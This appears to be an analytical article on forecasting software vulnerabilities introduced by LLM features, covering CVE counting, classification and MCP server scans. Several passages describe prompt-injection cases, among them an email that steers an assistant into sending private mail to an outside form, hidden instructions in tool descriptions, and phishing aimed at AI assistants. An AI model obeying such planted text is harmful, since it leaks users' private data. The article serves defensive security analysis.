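# Forecasting the vulnerability burden as LLM features spread through existing software

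## What a forecast of the vulnerability burden has to estimate

The vulnerability burden of a body of software is the number of exploitable flaws still present in the copies in use. To forecast it, an analyst must estimate how fast developers add such flaws, how fast people find and fix them, and how many of them attackers use. Companies have made forecasting harder by adding large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, to browsers, office suites, code editors, databases and business systems. An LLM feature is a part of a product that sends input to an LLM and uses its output. Each added feature can bring new flaws to the product.

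An email client might gain an assistant that can summarise the inbox and write and send messages. Before the change, the client only displayed a stranger's email, and nothing left the mailbox until the user pressed a button. Now the email's text enters the model's input alongside the user's request, and the client acts on the model's output. Anyone who knows the user's address could therefore send an email that gives them access to the mailbox's contents and the ability to send mail from it.

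*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) illustrates this arrangement with two invented characters. Alice lets an assistant draft and send emails for her, and the assistant looks up her older mail to get names and dates right. Bob sends Alice an email with instructions meant for the assistant. If the assistant follows them, Bob influences which documents it retrieves and what it writes, and can extract private information that way.

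Real products have had flaws of this sort. Simon Willison, in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, describes one in the email service Superhuman. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, text in one untrusted email made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other messages, some of them financial, legal or medical, to an outside web form. The company treated the flaw as urgent and released a fix. Attackers also know about this kind of flaw. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant.

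### The basic terms

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. "Flaw" means the same thing here. In the email client, the flaw is that outside text can steer an assistant that has access to private mail. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates how vulnerabilities are handled, defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, though an exploit for an LLM feature may be just a paragraph of English.

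A patch, or fix, is a change to the software that removes the flaw. An advisory is a public notice that describes the flaw and explains how to apply the patch. The two usually come out together, though CERT/CC notes that the advisory sometimes comes first. A CVE record is a public, uniquely numbered entry for one disclosed vulnerability. Issuers are the organisations that the CVE Program authorises to publish these records. Many are vendors that publish records for their own products. Others are research groups, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports of flaws.

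Three more terms are specific to LLM features. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions, as Bob's email does. An agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools. An assistant that only displays summaries becomes an agent when it can decide to send a message. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to models through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. An email assistant might use one to reach a calendar. These servers have flaws of their own. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CVE-2025-5273 in mcp-markdownify-server, where the attack depends on the model selecting a tool or composing the request to it.

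### The life of a flaw

Suppose the email company releases its assistant with the flaw in March. A researcher finds the flaw in June and reports it the same week. The company releases a fix in August, and one user installs it in October. The flaw's history has five events: introduction, discovery, report, fix and installation.

From March to June the flaw was a latent flaw, meaning it was present in software in use but nobody had reported it. From June to August it was a known unfixed flaw, because somebody had reported it but the maintainer had not released a fix. From August to October it counted as an uninstalled fix, because the fix existed but was not yet running on users' systems. The burden at any moment is the sum of the flaws in these three states.

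When a feature runs wholly on the vendor's servers, there is almost no time when a fix is available but not installed, because every user gets the fix when the vendor updates the servers. Fixes reach software on users' own machines gradually, so CERT/CC distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance, which is one installed copy. If a fix has reached 60% of copies, an analyst who wants precision can count the flaw as 0.4 of a flaw in the remaining burden.

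A forecast also has to estimate how long a flaw stays in each state. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a report by the code-hosting company GitHub, put the typical time before disclosure at 218 weeks. Fixing the flaw then took 4.4 weeks, alerting the projects that used the code took another 10, and applying the fix took one more. On these figures, a flaw is latent for about 93% of its life, so most of the burden consists of flaws that nobody can yet list. GitHub said that its method probably overstated the 218 weeks, while the final week probably understates the usual delay because it comes from the quickest quarter of active projects. The figures also predate the use of capable AI systems to search code, which could shorten the latent period considerably. Still, a long latent period means that flaws are reported well after they are introduced, and those in a feature released this year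 may surface over several years.

An attack can come at any stage of a vulnerability's history. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* counts the possible orders of six events: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, users deploy the fix, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and attacks occur. There are 720 orders, but a vendor has to know of a flaw before fixing it, and a fix has to exist before anyone deploys it, which leaves 120. The paper also assumes that the vendor learns of the flaw before the public does or immediately after, and that a public exploit informs the public of the flaw, which reduces the number to 70. Attacks come first in some of those 70 histories and last in others.

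Attackers may already know about a latent flaw. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) describes an earlier study of data from 11 million computers, which found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for 312 days on average.

### Why the yearly count of CVE records is not the burden

The vulnerability burden is the stock of vulnerabilities that exist at a given moment. It can't be determined from the number of CVE records published in a year, which news reports usually use to measure the state of software security, because that number counts disclosures over a period.

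Latent flaws have no records, by definition. Known unfixed flaws have few. The CVE Program's rules tell issuers to assign a number whether or not a fix exists, but the program ties a record to public disclosure, and vendors mostly wait for a fix before disclosing. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) covers packages in Maven, a distribution system for Java code. It found that for about 82% of the flaws studied, a fixed release was ready when the US National Vulnerability Database disclosed the flaw. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found that in 78% of cases in an earlier sample, the public learned of the flaw only after the vendor had a fix available, and that seven flaws never got one. So a typical record marks when a flaw turns from known and unfixed into an uninstalled fix.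 The record remains after users install that fix, so a flaw still counts towards its year even if no computer has it any more.

The number of CVE entries also doesn't match the number of vulnerable products. When many products share the same vulnerable code, the CVE rules require one number for all of them. Products that were never publicly available normally get none, which leaves out an assistant that a bank builds for its own staff. CERT/CC adds that operators can repair many flaws in cloud services in place, often without any public disclosure. This lack of disclosure matters particularly for LLM features because so many run on vendors' servers.

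*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of disclosure counts, acknowledges both limits. Its data cover only disclosed vulnerabilities, not all those that exist, and they don't show whether or when users installed a vendor's fix.

### Five quantities, and a small example

A forecast of the burden and of the attacks on it needs estimates of five things:

- Flaws introduced: the number of new flaws that enter software in use each month.
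- Share found per month: the fraction of latent flaws that somebody reports during the month.
- Share fixed: the fraction of known unfixed flaws for which the maintainer releases a fix during the month.
- Share installed: the fraction of uninstalled fixes that reach users' systems during the month.
- Share attacked: the fraction of flaws in the burden that attackers use.

Public data are poor for all five. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy looked for dates on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation, which are among the most closely watched. They found a disclosure date for 98% and dated evidence of a patch for 15.7%. They did not find the date on which someone told the vendor for any of them. Dates of introduction are missing because the records list affected versions but not their release dates, and organisations do not publish their dates of installation. Even the dates of attack are unreliable.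 1,041 of them fall on days when a catalogue of exploited flaws listed or imported a backlog, so the attacks began earlier, often by years.

The table below uses invented numbers to show why the analyst cannot skip this work and read the trend from the reports. Both cases start with 100 latent flaws, 10 known unfixed flaws and 10 uninstalled fixes. The last four columns give end-of-month figures. For simplicity, every user installs a given fix at the same time.

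| Case | Month | Introduced | Reported | Fixes released | Fixes installed | Latent | Known unfixed | Uninstalled fixes | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Start | – | – | – | – | 100 | 10 | 10 | 120 |
| A | 1 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 94 | 10 | 8 | 112 |
| A | 2 | 4 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 78 | 12 | 10 | 100 |
| A | 3 | 4 | 30 | 28 | 26 | 52 | 14 | 12 | 78 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 108 | 14 | 12 | 134 |
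| B | 2 | 25 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 125 | 16 | 13 | 154 |
| B | 3 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 151 | 15 | 13 | 179 |

In case A, monthly reports rise from 10 to 30 while the burden falls by about a third. In case B, reports fall from 12 to 4 while the burden grows by half. Someone who saw only the reports would rank the two cases in the wrong order. Counting CVE records would not help, because records tend to appear with fixes, and releases of fixes also rise in case A and fall in case B.

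In the table, only introducing flaws adds to the burden, and only installing fixes subtracts from it. (In practice developers also delete flawed code, and users abandon products.) Reporting a flaw or releasing a fix moves the flaw from one column to the next without changing the total. An analyst who knows the number of latent flaws can use the reports to calculate the share found, but nobody knows that number for real software. In the first month of case A, people reported 10 of 100 latent flaws, or 10%. In the third, they reported 30 of 78, or 38%. In case B, the share fell from 12% to about 3%.

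In Case A, the total fell, but the number of reported flaws that users had not yet repaired rose from 20 to 26. Attackers can read advisories and study patches, so a smaller burden can temporarily be easier to attack. A forecast therefore needs a separate estimate of the share of flaws that attackers attack.

### Flaws in LLM features and flaws found by AI

Companies are adding LLM features, some of which contain flaws, and people are using AI systems to search all kinds of software for flaws. Public discussion tends to conflate these two developments. The Superhuman leak was a flaw in an LLM feature, regardless of who or what discovered it. A ten-year-old memory error in an operating system has nothing to do with LLM features, even if a model finds it.

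The headlines of 2026 mostly concern the use of AI to find vulnerabilities. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) collects 25 names for the flood of disclosures, including "Vulnpocalypse" and "Patchmageddon", and ties it to the arrival in April of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws. The events it lists involve ordinary software: a flaw in the programming language Java, critical flaws in PHP, and a record 622 fixes in one monthly update from Microsoft. Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic first shared the model, also focused on ordinary software. According to Mosk, it gave a group of large US organisations access for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software, including operating systems, browsers and network equipment that long predate any AI assistant.

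The age of the flaws supports the same conclusion. CVE records more than doubled in 2026, and *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found that from July to October people reported severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Code that old cannot belong to an LLM feature. The evidence is partial, because outside the Linux kernel the age is known for only 2 to 3% of records. The share of the flaws that AI found is also uncertain. Only 2.4 to 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026 name an AI system as the finder, but most records name no tool at all, so that share is a minimum.

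New LLM features raise the number of flaws introduced, while AI search raises the share of flaws found each month. AI search lowers the burden only if developers fix the flaws and users install the fixes. Case A could be a successful AI sweep of old code, and case B a rush of new LLM features that few people are examining. Both can happen in the same year, and then a single count of CVE records mixes them. Sorting the records by who or what found the flaw does not separate them, because an AI system can also find a flaw in an LLM feature, and that record belongs to both groups.

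## Deciding which flaws belong to LLM features

CVE-2024-11394 is a flaw in Transformers, a library that many developers use to run LLMs. An attacker who persuades someone to load a malicious model file can run code on that person's computer. An analyst could reasonably count this flaw because the library is made for language models, or leave it out because the attack succeeds while the file is loading, before any model generates text. Flaws like it far outnumber the ones in which a model takes part, so the choice can change a forecast by a factor of 20 to more than 100.

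Ma and colleagues, who discuss this example, call a flaw LLM-in-the-loop if an attacker can exploit it only when a model does something, such as writing code that the product then runs, choosing a tool, or producing output that the product displays unsafely. An LLM-ecosystem flaw is a conventional flaw in LLM-related software that an attacker can exploit without any action from the model. The Transformers flaw is an LLM-ecosystem flaw. The flaw in Alice's email assistant is LLM-in-the-loop, because Bob's email has no effect until the model reads it and acts on it.

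### How few flaws need a model

To find out how many flaws meet the stricter definition, Ma and colleagues built a dataset called LiLCVE (May 2026). They started from 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a platform that pays people who report flaws in AI software, and searched three public databases for vulnerabilities in them. Removing duplicates left 2,888. Five security researchers labelled each one independently, tracing the attacker's input through the software to the point where it did damage, and settled disagreements by discussion. They classed 116 as related to LLMs, and 41 of those as LLM-in-the-loop. They left a flaw out of the 41 if the evidence was insufficient, so the true number for these components may be somewhat higher.

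The flaws date from 2023 to 2025. Counting every flaw in the 230 components gives about 960 a year, while counting only LLM-in-the-loop flaws gives about 14.

| How the model takes part | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The product runs code or an expression that the model wrote | 20 |
| The product runs a database query that the model wrote | 7 |
| The model chooses a tool or fills in the request to it | 7 |
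| The product displays the model's output unsafely | 4 |
| The product parses the output, or passes it to other code, unsafely | 3 |

A flaw in Langroid, a framework for building agents, belongs in the first row. An attacker could get the agent to put a malicious expression into a query plan, which the program then evaluated as code. Only seven of the 41 flaws involve a model's choice or use of tools. That share may be out of date, because companies have deployed many more agents since 2025.

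Of the 41 flaws, 21 (51.2%) have the top severity rating, "critical". The paper's abstract puts this share 15.5 percentage points above that of LLM-ecosystem flaws and 30.3 above that of conventional flaws, but the body gives the differences as 28.8 and 35.1. The number 15.5 also appears in the body as a difference in repair rates, so the abstract may contain a copying error. An analyst shouldn't quote either pair until the discrepancy is resolved. The 51.2% is also imprecise, because with only 41 cases the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 66%.

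Other datasets also contain few flaws that need a model. Ma and colleagues reviewed an earlier collection of 1,229 vulnerabilities in LLM-related software and found that a model was a necessary step in only 11. In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) narrowed 4,157 reports to 529 flaws in 77 open-source projects. They classed 98 of these as specific to LLMs, but only 24 came from a failure to check a model's output.

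| Dataset | All flaws | Flaws that need a model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiLCVE | 2,888 | 41 | 70 |
| Earlier collection | 1,229 | 11 | 112 |
| Wang and colleagues | 529 | 24 | 22 |

Most of the other 74 "LLM-specific" flaws in Wang and colleagues' data would fail the stricter test. The largest group, 28 flaws, involves loading model files unsafely, and one of the team's examples is in Transformers. So one team calls this type of flaw specific to LLMs and the other calls it conventional. Both positions are defensible, but an analyst can't add the two counts or treat the difference between them as a trend.

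Counts of LLM-ecosystem flaws also vary widely between studies. Ma and colleagues found 75 in 230 components, while Wang and colleagues found about 500 flaws in 77 projects that did not depend on the model's output. The difference is too large to come from the software alone, and probably reflects how strictly each team judged whether a flaw was "related" to LLMs.

Counts that cover all of AI are larger still. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI of any kind, and two thirds of those were conventional flaws in AI software. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* covers more than 1,250 CVE records from 50 AI vendors. Counting by AI vendor is a poor way to measure flaws in LLM features, because it leaves out every company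 that has added an assistant to an older product.

### What the labels on a record describe

This sorting is hard because public records don't show whether a model took part in the attack. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, found no field for this in GitHub's advisory database, which lists the package, affected versions, severity and type of weakness. The researchers instead had to search for words such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp", which gave them 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026.

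They then sorted the 133 affected packages by reading their documentation. They called a package LLM-associated if it would lose its main purpose without an LLM. This group had 84 packages and 226 advisories. Another 16 packages, with 34 advisories, were general tools that often appear in LLM systems, such as databases that search text by meaning. The remaining 33 packages, with 35 advisories, had little to do with LLMs, so about one in eight keyword matches was a false alarm.

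The researchers drew 100 advisories at random from the remaining 260 and compared each flaw's label in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) with its category in a list of ten risks for LLM applications published by OWASP, a software security foundation. The CWE is a public catalogue of the mistakes that make software vulnerable. Its labels identify the mistake in the code, while the OWASP categories describe how a flaw becomes dangerous in a system built around a model.

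A flaw in the library spacy-llm has both a CWE label and an OWASP category. The library processed prompt templates in a way that let an attacker run code on the server. The CWE label is code injection, which would also apply if the templates were for web pages. The OWASP category is supply chain, because developers who build on the library bring the flaw into their own LLM systems.

Shifat and colleagues found no new class of coding weakness. Code injection was the most common label, given to 24 of the 295 advisories, followed by command injection and unsafe loading of data, with 22 each. All three weaknesses are much older than LLMs, so these labels can't distinguish LLM flaws from other flaws.

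CWE has a few labels made for AI. Cisco describes one, added in 2024, for products that fail to check AI-generated output. Another, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, covers prompts built so that the model can't tell a user's input from the developer's instructions. It had at least 29 CVE records listed under it in mid-November 2026. According to its guidance, a different label may be needed when the instructions come from an untrusted third party. Bob's email is such a case, so a search for the prompt-injection label could miss one of the main types of prompt injection.

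The OWASP categories are more informative, but they don't answer the question either. Supply chain was the most common, with 44 of the 100 advisories, and it includes services that lacked a login. Three categories relate more closely to what the model does: prompt injection (18), improper output handling (12) and excessive agency (20), which means the model has more freedom or permissions than it should. In total, 29 of the 100 advisories fall under at least one of these three, and many fall under two or all three.

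If that share holds for all 260 advisories, about 75 of them involve a model's action. The same search could therefore yield a count of 295, 260 or 75. The figure of 75 is rough, because the annotators did not assess whether the attack would fail without the model.

### Existing products are mostly missing

All of these studies except Maugeri's concentrate on software made for building or running AI systems, which is a problem for a forecast about LLM features in existing products. For example, a record in the GCVE database describes a flaw in GitLab EE, a platform for managing software projects, that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. GitLab's main functions would still work without an LLM, so it would fail Shifat and colleagues' test for an LLM-associated package. Yet this is the kind of flaw that companies introduce when they add an assistant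 to an existing product.

The proportions measured in LLM tools may not hold for browsers and office suites. Most flaws in those products would have nothing to do with their LLM features, so an analyst needs to count only the flaws that do, which usually means reading each advisory.

### Flaws that never get a public record

Under the CVE rules in force since 25 August 2026, an issuer must not refuse a CVE number solely because a flaw is in a cloud service or an AI system. The CVE Program recommends disclosure when a flaw could cause significant harm or when someone other than the vendor has to act or assess the risk. If a vendor fixes a flaw in its hosted LLM assistant overnight and judges that the danger was small, neither condition applies and disclosure is optional.

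Some vendors publish CVE records for flaws in their hosted services. EchoLeak, a critical flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract data without the user clicking on anything, has a CVE number and is listed in Black Kite's *The AI Factor*. According to CVE Program minutes (2024), Google had started issuing "No Action" CVEs, following a similar initiative by Microsoft that June. Such decisions raise the number of recorded flaws in hosted services even if the services are no less secure than before. Issuers must tag a record when every known product in it exists only as a hosted service, so analysts can track those flaws separately.

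In other cases the vendor doesn't accept that the issue is a vulnerability. The issuer whose remit best covers the issue, often the vendor itself, has the first chance to assign a number. If it decides that an undisclosed issue is not a vulnerability, the person who reported it has to open a dispute. If the issue is already public and the issuer declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation in the programme must decide.

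The rules also advise against treating a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" defence as a vulnerability, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw. A filter for malicious prompts is probably one such defence. According to Zafran's *No CVE No Problem*, the CVE Program's AI working group took a similar position in its early work. Prompt injection that only evades detection would generally not qualify, but prompt injection that exposes personal data could.

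NVIDIA argues that a CVE record for an individual model is usually a mistake, because the real vulnerabilities are in the applications and frameworks around it. The working group similarly told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications, and presented a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products should get CVE numbers.

Agreeing on particular cases has been harder. A survey of the group's members about which cases should get a CVE number produced "surprisingly mixed results", according to minutes from the CVE Program (2025). Later minutes show that by May 2025 the group was also planning to define tags for AI-related records, but the August 2026 rules specify a tag for hosted services and none for AI. Two issuers could therefore still treat the same prompt injection differently, and firmer guidance could change the number of records even if the software stayed the same.

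### A procedure for counting

An analyst should keep two series, a narrow one of LLM-in-the-loop flaws and a broad one that adds LLM-ecosystem flaws. The narrow series more closely tracks what is new about LLM features, but it is small. At 14 flaws a year, chance alone would typically move the annual total by about four in either direction, and monthly figures would be almost meaningless.

The broad series is large enough to show a trend, and the flaws it counts matter to anyone who runs the software. Wang and colleagues checked 63,243 LLM services reachable from the internet and found that 45.6% had at least one known flaw that attackers could exploit remotely. But the broad series may rise only because AI tools get better at finding flaws.

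The rules for inclusion should be in writing before anyone starts to count. A workable set would be:

1. Count each flaw once, even if several databases list it, and date it by its first public disclosure.
2. Put a flaw in the broad series if it is in LLM-related software or in the part of an existing product that provides the LLM feature.
3. Put it in the narrow series as well if the attack would fail when fixed, harmless text replaced the model's output.
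4. If the advisory, the patch and the public discussion don't settle rule 3, mark the case "unclear" and give the narrow count with and without such cases.
5. Record who or what found the flaw, but don't use that to decide whether it counts.
6. Mark flaws in services that exist only in hosted form.

Under these rules the Transformers flaw goes into the broad series only, and the GitLab flaw goes into both. A memory error elsewhere in GitLab goes into neither.

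Two people should apply the rules independently to the same sample before they divide up the rest. The percentage of cases on which they agree is misleading here, because most records are obvious exclusions. Suppose that they read 200 records. Both include 16, both exclude 170, and each includes 7 that the other excludes. They agree on 93%. But each included 11.5% of the records, and two people who did so at random would agree about 79.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

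kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.93 − 0.796) / (1 − 0.796) ≈ 0.66

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Wang and colleagues' two labellers started at 0.65. They clarified their definitions, labelled another tenth of the data and reached 0.91. An analyst who gets 0.66 should do the same, because at that level the count depends noticeably on who does the labelling.

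The last step is to estimate how many cases the search missed. Many studies check only the records they kept. Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, checked 270 packages, 2% of those their filter accepted, and found that 94.8% were classified correctly. This kind of check can find accepted packages that don't belong, but finding those the filter wrongly rejected requires reading a sample of the rejects.

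Suppose that a year's data contain 10,000 records. A keyword search selects 600, and the reviewers find 60 narrow cases among them. They then read 500 of the 9,400 rejected records, chosen at random, and find 2 more. The estimate is:

missed cases = 9,400 × 2 / 500 ≈ 38

total = 60 + 38 = 98

The search found only about 61% of the narrow cases. The correction is very uncertain because it rests on two missed cases, and the 95% interval for the total is about 65 to 195. If the reviewers read 2,000 rejects and found 8 missed cases, the estimate would still be 98, but the interval would narrow to about 76 to 134. The correction covers only flaws with a public record in the data, so it can't account for flaws repaired silently in hosted services or flaws in private software.

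The reviewers need to repeat the check every year. If vendors started mentioning LLMs more often in their advisories, the same keywords might find 80% of cases instead of 61%. Even if the true number stayed at 98, the uncorrected count would rise from 60 to 78, an apparent increase of 30%.

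## Measuring how fast LLM features spread and how many flaws they bring

With counting rules in place, an analyst can estimate how many flaws developers introduce each month:

flaws introduced per month = (new integrations per month × flaws per new integration) + (changes per month × flaws per change)

An integration is one connection between a piece of software and an LLM, such as an assistant in an email client or an MCP server. Flaws per new integration is the average number of distinct flaws in an integration when it first ships. A change is a release that alters what an existing integration can read, do or output. If developers in one month ship 5,000 new integrations with an average of 0.05 flaws each and make 20,000 changes that add an average of 0.002 flaws each, they introduce 250 + 40 = 290 flaws.

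Published figures on code changes use a smaller unit and cover all software. According to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*, GitHub now receives 7.4 billion commits (saved sets of changes) a month, six times as many as a year earlier. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of proposed code changes in September, up from 17% in March. Releases are a safer unit than commits, because an agent that saves its work ten times instead of twice makes five times as many commits but probably not five times as many mistakes.

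Changes to existing integrations are common. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which followed MCP servers through successive versions, found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1% by the latest version. There appears to be no good measurement of flaws per change in LLM features, so an analyst has to assume a range.

### Measures of spread

No single source counts all LLM integrations, but package collections are the easiest place to start. Hu and colleagues found 13,486 LLM-related packages in the main collections for Python and JavaScript, and 1,891 of the packages in their data depended directly on the library for calling OpenAI's models. Counting packages leaves out commercial products whose code is private and includes packages that nobody uses.

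Counts of GitHub repositories have the same two problems. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites earlier work that found only 583 "non-toy" MCP repositories after requiring at least ten stars (roughly GitHub's version of bookmarks). It also notes that existing datasets leave out repositories that use MCP without being mainly about it. Such datasets would often miss an established product that adds an LLM feature.

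The official MCP registry provides more current data. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) counted 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, a net gain of about 195 a day. Many of the entries don't work. Afsar drew 400 locally installed servers at random and tried to start each one once, without credentials. Of these, 48.8% started, 13.3% needed credentials and 37.5% failed. A second attempt might have started a few more.

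Unofficial server directories overlap little. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) compared three and found 862 servers listed in all of them, but 3,494 in one directory alone. Adding up their totals therefore counts some servers more than once, and using only one directory misses thousands.

Download counts come closer to measuring actual use, but *How are AI agents used?* (2026) could match only 3,854 of 19,388 MCP servers to download data. These counts track installations, not how often an agent calls a tool, and they exclude remote servers and the ready-made connectors in chatbots.

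Internet scans find live servers, including unlisted ones. They miss servers on private networks and on users' own computers, and 43.6% of the registry's entries in August were only for local installation.

Enterprise surveys can cover private systems that the other measures leave out. But a company that reports using LLMs may have one integration or a thousand, and it may not know which of its suppliers have added an assistant. There is no fixed way to convert a rise in the share of companies using LLMs into a number of new integrations.

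The number of people using a personal agent may grow without adding any new flaws, because each new user installs the same software. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports a scan count of 63,070 live copies of the agent OpenClaw on 31 March 2026, well below the February peak. The scan counted copies reachable from the internet, not users.

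### Projecting the spread

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of potential adopters. The logistic curve describes this pattern:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

N(t) is the number of integrations at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate, and m is the midpoint, the time when N reaches half of K. New integrations per day equal r × N × (1 − N/K), which peaks at the midpoint and then falls.

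While N is far below K, the curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth. Early data can therefore give a fair estimate of r but very little information about K. The two registry counts show how much this matters. A logistic curve can pass through both of them for any ceiling above 24,135:

| Assumed ceiling | Growth rate per day | Servers after 90 days | Servers after a year | Peak in new servers |
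|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.0163 | 40,000 | 50,000 | Within a week |
| 200,000 | 0.0108 | 53,000 | 175,000 | After six months |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0099 | 57,000 | 476,000 | After a year |

The 90-day projections differ by a factor of 1.4, and the one-year projections by a factor of almost ten. Depending on the curve, the number of new servers per month is either about to fall or will keep rising until August 2027. More counts would help, but the ceiling will stay uncertain until growth clearly slows. An analyst should therefore run the forecast with several ceilings and state each one as an assumption.

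The registry is also an imperfect guide to new integrations because some entries are old servers that developers have only recently listed. And because the curve tracks the net total, it doesn't count a new server that replaces an old one, although the new server can bring new flaws.

### MCP servers as a worked case

For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) scanned the internet for MCP servers four times between 15 and 24 July 2026. Padilla drew candidate addresses from eleven sources and confirmed 640 distinct servers by completing the protocol's opening exchange with each, then ran automated security tests on 414 of them. A server can appear in more than one row of the table below.

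| Finding | Servers |
|---|---|
| No OAuth login | 380 |
| Accepts malformed protocol messages | 52 |
| Tool poisoning, such as hidden instructions in a tool's description | 47 |
| Command injection | 38 |
| Fails to check the format of a tool's input | 31 |
| Sends requests to addresses that an attacker chooses | 29 |
| Lets an attacker manipulate the addresses of files or other resources | 24 |
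| Prompt injection through a tool's output | 22 |
| Exposes access tokens | 18 |
| Signs of risk in the server's supply chain | 14 |

Most of these are unconfirmed results from automated tests whose error rates nobody has measured. The first row counts servers without OAuth, which is only one login standard, so it includes servers that require another kind of key. In the third scan, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools without requiring any credentials, which is a better measure of open access than the 92% without OAuth.

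Padilla verified 68 vulnerabilities by hand, or about 0.16 per server (68 / 414), though one person did all the checking and the tests excluded servers that rejected the initial probes. Padilla's count of 687 tools that run system commands calls for more caution, because an earlier report by Censys, a company that scans the internet, gives the same number as a count of something else.

That earlier report, Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*, counted 12,520 MCP services on 28 April 2026, and an update gave over 21,000 on 6 May. Censys had started looking for them only on 24 April, so most of the increase probably came from the scan catching up with servers that were already there. Applying 0.16 flaws per server to the two estimates of exposure gives:

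| Source of the server count | Servers | Estimated flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Padilla, July | 640 | 105 |
| Censys, May | 21,000 | 3,450 |

The formula multiplies by the server count, so the 33-fold gap between the counts produces a 33-fold gap in the forecast. Better measurement of flaws per server can't close it. The 640 is too low for a global total because it includes only servers that appeared in Padilla's sources and responded during the scans, and Padilla treats it as a lower bound. The 21,000 is closer to the number of exposed installations, but those installations may not have flaws at the same rate as the 414 servers in the audit.

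Comparing scans by different teams to measure growth is also risky. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reported that the security company Bitsight had found roughly 1,000 exposed MCP servers in December 2025. Bitsight counted only servers with no authorisation controls, and the companies used different methods, so the 21-fold difference between its figure and the May figure five months later is not a reliable measure of growth.

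Even when one team runs every scan, it will overestimate the flaws introduced if it counts servers that come back online as new integrations. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were missing three days later. At that rate almost none would remain after 12 weeks, yet *MCPEvol-Bench* found that the share of remote servers still valid fell only from 72.7% to 52.0% over a 12-week period. Many of the July absences were probably temporary, for example because someone had closed a laptop.

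A scan of source code gives a second estimate of flaws per integration. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used AI to search more than 19,000 MCP repositories and estimated that 600 to 1,650 of them, or 3.1% to 8.6%, contained exploitable vulnerabilities. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI reported were exploitable, so counting the raw reports would overstate the number of flaws by a factor of about 24. The 3.1% to 8.6% range is the share of repositories with at least one flaw, so the average number of flaws per repository is at least 0.031 to 0.086.

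The registry gained about 5,850 servers a month in the summer of 2026. They would bring about 180 new flaws a month at 0.031 flaws per server, or about 960 at Padilla's rate of 0.16. If only half of the new entries work, the low estimate falls to about 90. The current monthly figure is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten, even before any assumption about the ceiling.

### The 24 recorded MCP flaws

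Few CVE records concern MCP. For *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched records from January 2025 to February 2026 for "MCP" or the protocol's full name and found 119. Many used the abbreviation for something else, such as chip packaging. After removing these, duplicates, and incomplete or unconfirmed records, they had 24 vulnerabilities.

Of the 24 flaws, 14 are critical and 7 are high severity, or 87.5% in total. With so few cases, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 96%. Selection is a larger problem than sample size, because researchers tend to look for serious flaws and request CVE numbers for them, while a developer may fix a minor flaw without telling anyone. The 87.5% therefore describes flaws that somebody thought worth recording and isn't a reliable estimate for all MCP flaws.

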